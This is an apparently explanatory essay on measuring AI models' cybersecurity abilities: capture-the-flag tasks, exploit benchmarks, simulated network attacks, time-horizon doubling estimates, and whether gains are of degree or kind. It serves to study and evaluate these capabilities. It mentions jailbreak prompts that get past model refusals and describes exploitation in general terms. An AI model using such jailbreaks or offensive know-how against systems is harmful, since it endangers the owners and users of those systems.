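# AI performance on cybersecurity tasks: how fast it is rising, and whether the gains are of degree or of kind

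## The tasks, the tests and the models

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, and carry an attack through a simulated company network without human help. Attackers and defenders can both use these skills, since a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models for these skills since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience, rose from below 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later.

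The meaning of a percentage like that depends on what the testers asked the model to do, and on how much computing and how many tries they allowed it.

### One flaw, from discovery to a network attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that could let someone break a system's security. One of the oldest kinds is the buffer overflow, a memory-safety flaw. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data, such as a file name, but never checks that the data will fit. Data that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, where the program keeps something else it needs.

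First, somebody has to find the flaw, one missing check in what may be millions of lines of code. A flaw that the program's maintainers do not know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it. Once they learn of it, they normally write a patch, and the flaw gets an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

A line of code that seems to lack a check may be safe, because the check may be somewhere else in the program. One way to test a suspected flaw is to produce an input that overruns the memory and crashes the program. A crash is good evidence that the flaw is real, and it may knock a service offline, but it doesn't yet give the person who caused it control of anything.

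Gaining control requires an exploit, a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden. Attackers most want arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program they choose on the target. To achieve this, the overflow must corrupt memory precisely enough that the program keeps running under the attacker's direction instead of crashing. Operating systems and browsers also have mitigations, protective measures that make memory errors hard to exploit. Many flaws can cause only a crash. ExploitGym is a test built on 898 real vulnerabilities. Its developers estimate that only 60–70% of these permit arbitrary code execution even with the standard mitigations off, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

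If the exploit works, the attacker controls one machine, but what they want is probably on another. To reach it, they have to learn what else is on the network, get passwords or other credentials, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine. Much of this requires no memory-safety flaw, because careless configuration is often enough. AISI divides one simulated attack of this kind into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

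Cybersecurity tasks test at least three skills (discovery, exploitation and network attack), and progress in one does not guarantee equal progress in the others. Epoch AI judged that Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was clearly a large advance at writing exploits, but that its advance at finding flaws was much harder to establish. Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, keeps separate suites for narrow challenges, complete attack workflows and zero-day discovery on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model solved 20 of the 22 narrow challenges at least once and averaged 59% on the complete workflows, but solved none of the "Elite" tasks in the discovery suite. The suites differ in difficulty as well as subject, so these figures do not show which skill is the model's weakest,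 but they do show that a score on one suite is a poor guide to the score on another.

The skills also reinforce each other. A model can confirm that a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it, and Epoch AI thinks this is part of why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained security puzzle that ends with the retrieval of a hidden string (the "flag"). Marking is easy because the model either produces the string or does not. AISI sorts its CTFs into four levels by the experience a human would need, from technical non-expert to expert, which typically means more than ten years in the field. Cybench, a public set, has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. A CTF exercises a skill in isolation, as AISI points out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber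 capabilities*, while a real attack may chain dozens of steps together. The puzzle's existence is also a large hint that there is a weakness to find, which a person auditing real code can't assume.

A second kind of test uses past vulnerabilities. CyberGym has 1,507 of them. The model receives a description of a vulnerability and must write code that crashes the program. The crash counts only if it does not also occur on the patched version, which checks that the model triggered the right flaw. The test covers little of discovery, because the model is given the description, and nothing of what an attacker would do after the crash. Anthropic reports that frontier models (the most capable of their time) produce some crash in more than 95% of cases when any flaw counts. Some of CyberGym's recorded failures may therefore be cases where a model crashed the program through a different flaw, and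 Epoch AI suspects that the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts.

Exploit-writing tests also start from a known flaw, but the model has to do more than cause a crash. On ExploitGym, it must achieve arbitrary code execution and prove it by reading a secret string. A second language model then judges whether it used the intended vulnerability. The flaws come from the Linux kernel, ordinary programs and V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench, in the version that Epoch AI describes, has 41 V8 flaws and leaves the standard mitigations on. It also gives partial credit, based on a ranking of 16 capabilities in which arbitrary code execution is the highest. A model can therefore improve on ExploitBench for some time before it would score anything on ExploitGym.

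In some exploit tests, the model must also find the flaw. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a set of vulnerable web applications, without giving the model a description of the flaw or the source code. None of these tests measures what an attacker could do after taking control of the machine.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a model can attempt a whole attack. In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network. Performance on its 32-step range, The Last Ones, can be measured in two quite different ways, by the share of runs that reach the end or by the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Because the steps come in sequence, a model that gets stuck early is never tested on the later ones. Mythos Preview at first failed on Cooling Tower, a range about industrial control systems, but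 AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part.

The larger omission is that AISI's ranges up to the spring of 2026 had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI has since built harder ranges. The network in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists among AISI's own caveats that this network still had no incident response team, cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

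These tests cover discovery, the first of the three skills, less well than the other two. Epoch AI found no public test of finding vulnerabilities in source code that still had room for higher scores. The difficulty is partly inherent, because a test needs an answer key, and an answer key can't include flaws that nobody has found. Most evidence about discovery comes from the flaws that models find in real software, where it is hard to know how much searching each one took.

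### Running and scoring a test

A language model by itself produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model proposes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result. The AISI trends report describes work in which two weeks of improving a scaffold raised a model's score on a set of development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, without any change to the model. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

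Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. A token budget caps how many a model may process in one attempt, so it is a rough proxy for computing cost. AISI gave models 2.5 million tokens on its easier CTFs, 50 million on the advanced ones and 100 million on The Last Ones. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the cap, so it would probably have scored higher with a larger budget. AISI reported in the summer of 2026 that raising the cap also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, which complicates comparisons between a new model on a large budget and an old one on a small budget.

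Testers also differ in how many tries they count. The usual measure, written pass@1, is the average success rate of single attempts. Others count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds: Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) uses pass@8, and OpenAI uses pass@12 for its CTFs and pass@16 for its ranges. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

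1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 10%, that comes to 57% for eight attempts and 81% for sixteen. But the formula applies to one task at a time. A 10% average over a whole suite might mean that the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case extra attempts add nothing. Which measure is more relevant depends on the attack. Someone probing a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a hundred times unnoticed, but inside a guarded network the first failure may end the attack.

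Every test eventually becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen well below 100%, because some tasks have faulty instructions or no solution. Epoch AI puts the practical ceiling of CyberGym at 95% or lower and that of ExploitGym at about 65%. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked level with Mythos Preview partly because many of the tests used to compare them were nearly saturated. Newer and harder tests showed a gap between the two.

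AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, and run monitoring systems that block some of what gets through. With these safeguards on, a cyber test would measure how readily a model refuses as much as how capable it is, and a stronger model could easily score lower than a weaker one. OpenAI reports that in its own tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To measure ability, testers therefore often run models with the safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy. The resulting scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the public product, but they are the right ones for judging the worst case, because by late 2025 AISI had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it had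 tested.

### The models

Seven models appear repeatedly in the evidence, three from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Dates marked "by" in the table are those of early outside evaluations. AISI evaluated GPT-5.5, and METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February | Second to Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in AISI's April results |
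| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | For selected organisations, to secure their software |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | by early May | Second model to finish one of AISI's ranges |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | Modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests, by Anthropic's account |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | by June | Usual point of comparison for GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Solved Zero Energy |
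| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | Solved Zero Energy faster and more cheaply |

The September date comes from MindFort, a security vendor. The November date is when OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model.

"Mythos Preview" refers to both an early internal version and the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some published scores belong to the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI attributes part of the argument over whether Mythos was overhyped to confusion between the two. Scores for GPT-6 Cyber should also be kept separate from those for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised offshoot of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work and offers only to approved customers, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026)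 describes.

When the two Astra models solved Zero Energy, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, Help Net Security reports. That could describe models that had quickly got better at what earlier models could already do, or models that had begun to do something earlier ones could not do at all. How fast is performance on these tasks rising, and are the gains of degree or of kind?

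## What could make a gain in ability a difference of kind

A gain in ability can be a difference of both degree and kind. Water warms gradually, and at 100°C it turns into steam. Philosophers have long used cases like this to argue that a large enough difference of degree becomes a difference of kind. Applying the argument to AI models requires a criterion for when that happens. There are at least five candidates, and a model can meet one but not another.

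### Quantity turning into quality

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel used the water example in *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences* to explain "measure", his term for the quantity on which a thing's quality depends. The quantity can vary within a certain range without changing the quality, as when water stays liquid between 20°C and 60°C, but past a limit the quality changes too. Hegel thought the same holds for political states. A few thousand more inhabitants make no difference to a country's constitution, but the constitution of a small Swiss canton would not suit a great kingdom.

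Hegel argued in *Science of Logic* that gradualness, which people often use to explain a change, describes only the change in quantity. In a passage quoted in Burbidge's *On rupture, closure and dialectic* (1997), he insists that water does not harden little by little as it cools, even though its temperature falls smoothly. If he was right, a smooth curve of test scores does not prove that nothing new has happened.

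Some things change abruptly, as water does when it boils, but others change gradually. Butter softens over a range of temperatures, and nobody could name the degree at which it stops being hard. In *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, the British philosopher McTaggart (1910) complained that Hegel assumes, without argument, that a thing's nature depends on its quantity in the way the water example suggests. We can tell whether a particular quantity has a threshold like water's boiling point only by examining the facts of the case.

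Friedrich Engels made a similar point in *Anti-Dühring*, while defending Hegel's law that quantity turns into quality. The critic Eugen Dühring had mocked Karl Marx for supposedly using the law to conclude that a sum of money becomes capital once it is big enough. Engels replied that Marx had first worked out the minimum, and only then remarked that it was an instance of the law. Marx supposed that each labourer works eight hours a day to cover his own wages and four more for his employer. An employer with two labourers can therefore live only as well as one of them does. To live twice as well and put half of the surplus back into the business, he needs eight labourers. So the law can't serve as a premise. Anyone who claims that AI models have crossed a threshold has to find the threshold and explain why it lies there.

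In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea a scientific form. He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, but denied that anyone could work out the rest of science from them. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary". His main mechanism was broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple parts settles into a state less symmetrical than the laws that govern it. For example, the laws of physics are the same at every point in space, but the atoms of a crystal line up at particular points. On this view, we can recognise a difference of kind when the old description is no longer enough. That is a reason to look at what an AI model does during a task as well as how often it succeeds.

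Machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to AI. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), he started from Anderson's essay and argued that quantitative changes lead to new and unexpected phenomena in many fields besides physics. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he restated that future AI systems will often acquire capabilities that nobody designed or intended, simply as a result of scaling. Scaling means building larger models and training them with more data and computing.

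This is a forecast that there will be surprises, but it gives no way to tell a surprise from a large ordinary gain. Researchers still dispute whether such "emergent" abilities appear suddenly or only look sudden because of how testers score them. The forecast is also about where abilities come from, which is separate from how new they are. If GPT-6 Cyber can do something that no earlier model could, that ability is new even though OpenAI deliberately trained the model for security work.

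### The heap

An obvious objection to talk of kinds is that nobody can say where one kind ends and the next begins. The ancient version is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no amount of wheat is a heap. Hegel discusses this together with a similar puzzle about a horse's tail, which never seems to become bald through the loss of one hair. The same reasoning applies to AI models. No single small improvement gives a model the ability to break into a network, so apparently no series of small improvements does either.

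But the same reasoning works just as well backwards. If a model can break into a network, and no single small decline would take that ability away, then the weakest model must have it too. Reasoning that leads to both conclusions can't establish either. Hegel's explanation was that people who keep answering "no, one hair makes no difference" forget that the hairs add up.

The best reply to the paradox is that the two sides of a boundary can differ even when the boundary is blurred. Noon differs from midnight even though dusk has no exact beginning. Similarly, a model that completes a network attack in none of a hundred attempts differs from one that completes it in ninety, even if nobody knows how to classify a model that completes it in ten. The paradox does make it futile to look for the exact release at which models crossed the boundary. It is better to compare clear cases, or to fix a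 cut-off in advance and admit that its exact position is partly arbitrary.

### Five senses of "qualitative"

Commentators who call a model such as Claude Mythos Preview a leap may mean that its result is a *break in the trend*. To show this, an analyst must fit a trend to the earlier models alone and find that the new result lies outside the margin of error. The claim still fails if the gap closes when testers give the older models the same token budget and scaffold.

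A break in the trend is only a change in the speed of progress. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every six months. In five years it grows from ten minutes to about 170 hours, a month of full-time work, without a break in the trend. Most people would still say that something had changed in kind. Conversely, a model might jump far above the trend on easy puzzles and gain no ability that anyone cares about.

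*First success* is closer to what people have in mind in the five-year example. It means that a class of tasks goes from almost no success to repeatable success. Showing this requires many runs of old and new models on tasks of the same class. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about one time in twenty. A claim of first success is wrong if the older model succeeds when run fifty more times, or if the new model's success can't be repeated.

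Testers usually compare models at one budget of attempts or computing, and an older model that failed might have succeeded with a larger one. *Beyond any budget* is the stronger claim that earlier models could not reach the result with any realistic budget. To support it, testers need to run the older model at several budgets and find that its success rate levels off well short of the result. One success by the older model at a hundred times the original budget would refute the claim, if somebody could plausibly pay for it.

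The word "realistic" matters here because the claim is about price. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each independent attempt, it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At $10 an attempt, that costs about $7,000, which many criminals could afford. A model with a one-in-a-billion chance would need about $7 billion, so for practical purposes it can't do the task, even though its chance isn't zero.

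A model has a *new method* if it solves tasks by a kind of activity that earlier models did not show. Scores alone can't reveal this, so someone has to read the transcripts, the records of what each model did. The model must also fail at the tasks without that activity. The claim is wrong if the older transcripts contain the same activity done less often or less well, or if the scaffold supplied it. Whether a method counts as new also depends on how finely the activity is described. A very detailed description would make something in every transcript unprecedented, and a very coarse one, such as "typing commands and reading the replies", would cover all hacking. The description should therefore be one that security specialists already used before the model existed.

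The remaining sense is *changed consequences*, meaning that the ability alters who can attack or what defenders must do. Evidence for this has to come from outside the test. For example, people with no training might now carry out attacks that used to need a specialist, or a company that could once wait a month to install a patch might now have to install it within a day. The claim fails if the same people attack by the same means and the same defences stop them, however much scores have risen.

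The consequences of AI attacks can change without any new ability. If the price of a successful attack fell from $100,000 to $100, many more people could afford one, even though the models would be doing nothing new. Conversely, a model might complete a famously hard attack for the first time, but at a cost of several million dollars a run. That would count as a first success, and perhaps as beyond any earlier model's budget, but it would make hardly anyone less secure.

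### Fuzzers, Mayhem and a thousand novices

Security researchers used fuzzers to find bugs long before language models existed. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on random or slightly altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Fuzzers don't understand the programs they test, but by trying many inputs they have found flaws that no human reader had noticed. Finding a zero-day therefore doesn't by itself show that an AI model is different in kind. Fuzzers also changed the consequences, since they let developers test their software on millions of inputs overnight.

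They also show the limits of trying more inputs. Suppose a flaw can be reached only by an input that contains one particular sequence of four bytes. There are about 4.3 billion possible sequences, and a fuzzer that tries a million random ones a second makes that many tries in about 72 minutes. If the sequence is eight bytes long, making as many tries as there are possible sequences takes about 585,000 years. Symbolic execution, a technique older than language models, instead treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and solves for the value that passes the check. It can quickly reach a result that is out of practical reach for blind guessing. This example is a difference of kind in both senses, but a new method may only do with fewer resources what the old one could already do.

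The highest attack score in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge came from a combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final in August 2016. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes a contest of almost ten hours between seven systems. Without human help, each had to find flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, patch its own copies, and exploit the flaws its opponents had left open. eWeek reported that the systems wrote 421 replacement programs over 96 rounds. They also fixed some flaws that the organisers had not meant to include, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest's data. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight, which he said "didn't go very far".

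The comparison seems fair in that this was a first success, but it all happened on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had built for the purpose. The security company Trail of Bits explained in *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) that DECREE had seven system calls (the requests that a program can make of the operating system) and no threads, signals or shared memory. DARPA had described DECREE at its launch as "incompatible with any other software in the world", so a machine that could attack only DECREE programs was no threat to ordinary computers.

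The winning system, Mayhem, then played against human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and came last of 15. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest, reports that Mayhem scored 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, and that it pulled ahead of human teams many times during play. In ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, members of the team behind Mayhem attribute the result partly to technical problems and partly to the machine's lack of flexibility. DARPA's contest had used around a hundred programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, whereas DEF CON used perhaps a dozen and was much harder. According to lecture slides from ISSISP (2017), a summer school on software security, DARPA's machines as a group could identify and patch critical flaws, such as the real-world Heartbleed bug, in under five minutes,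 but they missed many others and human teams easily beat them.

So Mayhem and its contemporaries were the first machines to find, exploit and patch flaws on their own, about a decade before language models did, but they fell short of human standards and had few immediate consequences outside the contest. Language models were the first to do this in ordinary software, which is a large difference.

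The last case involves no gain in anyone's skill. An expert might complete a task nine times in ten and a novice one time in a hundred. If a thousand novices try it independently, and failure carries no penalty, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%. If the novices are copies of a cheap model, this could change the consequences a good deal, because whoever rents them no longer needs the expert. But a novice could already do the task occasionally, so this is not a first success, and it involves no new method.

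The calculation overstates the novices' chances. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand runs may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts. If the task requires an idea that no run ever produces, adding more runs does not help.

A thousand novices who work together might have an ability that none of them has alone. Engels ends his chapter with Napoleon's account of the French cavalry, who rode badly but had discipline, and the Mamelukes, who were superb horsemen without it. Two Mamelukes could beat three Frenchmen and a hundred were equal to a hundred, but a thousand Frenchmen always defeated fifteen hundred Mamelukes. The French won the larger fights because discipline takes effect only in a body of a certain size. Similarly, a group of model copies that divide up a job and share what they learn might use a method that no single copy uses. To detect it, testers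 would have to test the whole system, including its scaffold and all its copies.

### The argument in three premises

The usual case for a difference of kind runs as follows, where X is some task or class of tasks:

1. No earlier system could do X unaided.
2. A present system does X reliably.
3. Nobody picked X as the dividing line after seeing the results.

Therefore the present system differs in kind from earlier ones.

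The first premise is open to doubt because "could not" usually means "did not, when somebody tried". The testers may have given the older model few runs, a small token budget or a poor scaffold, any of which can lower its score. Defenders of the premise can answer by rerunning the older model with today's scaffold and budget, and by replacing "could not" with an upper limit on its success rate. They also have to consider earlier systems that were not language models, such as Mayhem. They can exclude Mayhem by restricting X to attacks on ordinary software, as long as they have an independent reason for the restriction.

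The weak word in the second premise is "reliably". Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a sample so small that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Suppose an earlier model had failed all ten of its attempts. If the two models were equally good and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would still fall to the newer model about one time in ten by chance. More attempts would solve that problem. Whether three in ten is reliable enough for an attacker depends on the consequences of failure. A 10% success rate may be plenty against a private copy of a program, while 30% may be too low against a guarded network. The premise should therefore name the setting, and a success in a simulation without defenders supports it only for that setting.

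Choosing X after seeing the results can undermine the third premise, because one can nearly always find a suitable X. A 32-step attack has 32 places to draw a line, and a model that gets one step further than its predecessors is the first to reach that step. With dozens of tests and several ways to score each, almost every release will be the first to do something.

One reply is to point to lines drawn in advance. DARPA announced its challenge in 2013, three years before any machine met it. Another is to choose lines that matter for reasons independent of AI. Security engineers cared about arbitrary code execution long before any model achieved it, because it gives an attacker control of the machine. There is no similar reason to single out step 19 of a simulated attack. It also helps to ask whether people who had not seen the results would have drawn the line in the same place.

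Even if all three premises hold, they establish only a first success at X. Showing that older models could not have achieved the same result with more computing, or that the new one works by a different method, takes further evidence. Mayhem and its rivals satisfied the premises fairly well when X was finding and patching flaws in DECREE programs, but people who ran Windows did not need to change how they defended it.

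## How fast the length of completed tasks is growing

Test scores are a poor measure of how fast models are improving because they can't rise above 100%. The best models' success rate on AISI's apprentice-level tasks had reached 50% by late 2025, and it will hardly move as it nears 100%, however fast the models improve. Harder tasks postpone this problem, and in 2025 AISI saw a model complete expert-level tasks for the first time. But a rising score at one level and a first success at another don't give a single rate of improvement.

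In March 2025, METR published a measure that avoids this problem. A model's time horizon is how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs for the same task. The measure has no built-in ceiling, because testers can keep adding longer tasks, and it puts models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale.

### From test results to a time horizon

The method has five steps:

1. Time skilled people on every task, or have experts estimate how long it would take.
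2. Run each model on all the tasks and record which ones it completes.
3. For each model, fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, or through 80% for a stricter standard. This is the horizon.
5. Plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential through them. The doubling time comes from this last curve.

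METR worked on software engineering. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, carried the method over to hacking. The curve in step 3 comes from item response theory, as Peters explains, which exam designers invented to compare students who had sat different papers. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, on the same scale. With a model in place of the student, the formula is

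P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the task's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder. METR's idea was to set *β* to the logarithm of the time a human expert needs, so going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from four hours to eight. When *β* equals *θ*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so the 50% horizon is the task length whose logarithm is *θ*. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is where *β* = *θ* − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*a*.

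Suppose that a model's odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length (*a* ≈ 0.69, if we count length in doublings). If the model has even odds on a 60-minute task, it has odds of two to one on a 30-minute task and four to one, or 80%, on a 15-minute task. Its 50% horizon is therefore an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, so it would be a mistake to compare its 50% horizon with another model's 80% horizon. But if *a* is the same for every model, the two horizons keep the same ratio and therefore double at the same pace. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was the same at both levels.

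A time horizon applies only to the kind of tasks and the setup used to measure it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to those in AISI's suite, which are self-contained exercises such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code.

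The 16 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security, but that is machine time and doesn't measure the model's horizon. The 80% is an average over tasks of a given length, so it may not hold for a particular task. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly and easily complete others that humans find hard.

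### What a doubling time implies

If the horizon today is *h* and the doubling time is *D* months, then after *m* months the horizon is

*h* × 2^(*m*/*D*)

AISI has published two doubling times, 4.7 months and 8 months. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, a year of growth gives about 94 minutes at the faster rate and about 45 minutes at the slower one. After two years the figures are 9.2 hours and 2.1 hours, a more than fourfold difference.

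The formula also gives the time needed to reach a given task length. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or just under five doublings. That would take 23 months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one. AISI describes the exponential as an imperfect model of past results and does not offer it as a forecast.

### AISI's estimates

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of completed tasks was doubling every eight months. Its December trends report gives the same figure for the 50% horizon, which grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called the eight months an "estimated upper bound", meaning that the real doubling time might be shorter.

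The February 2026 estimate was a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. This is a little over half the figure in the trends report, but the two estimates cover different periods. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The data in the trends report go back almost two years further. A fit that leaves out a slow early period gives a shorter doubling time even if nothing has changed in the last few months, so the two figures don't show that progress became almost twice as fast over one winter. They do suggest that one exponential doesn't describe the whole period well, because the best models have improved faster since late 2024 than they did before.

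An exponential curve fitted to a small number of models could depend heavily on one of them. AISI checked this by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means growth of about 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. This range isn't a full margin of error, because the check can't detect problems that affect all the models at once, such as a mistake in the human completion times.

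Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both estimates. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (14 May 2026) quotes AISI's finding that they had "significantly outperformed" the 4.7-month trend. The suite's six longest tasks would each take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. If Sonnet 4.5 had been exactly on the trend line, doubling every 4.7 months would have brought the 80% horizon to only about 40 minutes by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

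METR's figures for software engineering are a partial check on AISI's trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the current edition, applies the original method to a larger set of tasks. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR chose different tasks and timed different people, so the speed of AISI's trend is unlikely to come from a quirk of its task suite. But both organisations measure roughly the same models by the same method, so any weakness in the method will affect both results.

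### Peters and Lyptus Research

Sean Peters, a software engineer, estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every five months and that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. He did the work as a hobby and paid for the computing himself. He ran nine models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), on 552 tasks from five sets, and fitted the trend to the seven models that had been the best of their time. Two of the sets contain short command-line exercises, some of which take an expert about a second, and the other three contain CTFs of up to 25 hours.

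Peters acknowledged the study's weaknesses. Each model had one attempt at each task and at most 25 tool calls. That left a lot to luck, which is how he explains why the small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of o3, a larger model from the same company. Only the 40 Cybench tasks had human times from actual competitions. He estimated the times for most of the other tasks with the help of an AI model, and relied on it more for longer tasks because he is not a security specialist.

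The follow-up was meant to fix these problems. In a later note, Peters said he and Jack Payne would add real vulnerabilities to the CTFs, run each model several times, and pay a professional to estimate the human times. The work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a page on the grant-funding site Manifund, that the published study cost about $70,000 and drew on ten professional security practitioners.

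Lyptus tested models on 291 tasks and found that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019, and every 5.7 months for models since 2024, according to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders. The horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are from February 2026 and were above the two trend lines. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds. Going from 30 seconds to three hours takes about eight and a half doublings, or about seven years at 9.8 months each, which matches the time between GPT-2 and the February 2026 models.

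Lyptus also found that GLM-5, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Since that is also the doubling time, a model that far behind has about half the leaders' horizon. In the summer of 2026, AISI compared success rates on 70 of its own tasks and found that the later GLM-5.2 was four months behind.

The estimates side by side:

| Estimate | Tasks | Models covered | Success level | Doubling time |
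|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software | Since 2019 | 50% | About 7 months |
| Peters, mid-2025 | Hacking | 2019 to June 2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, late 2025 | Hacking | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
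| METR's data, as calculated by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

Most of the table fits the idea that progress sped up in 2024. The series that start earlier have doubling times of seven months or more, and those that start in 2024 have doubling times of four to six months. The exception is Peters's estimate of a five-month doubling time over the whole period from 2019. Lyptus, which grew out of his project, found a doubling time almost twice as long.

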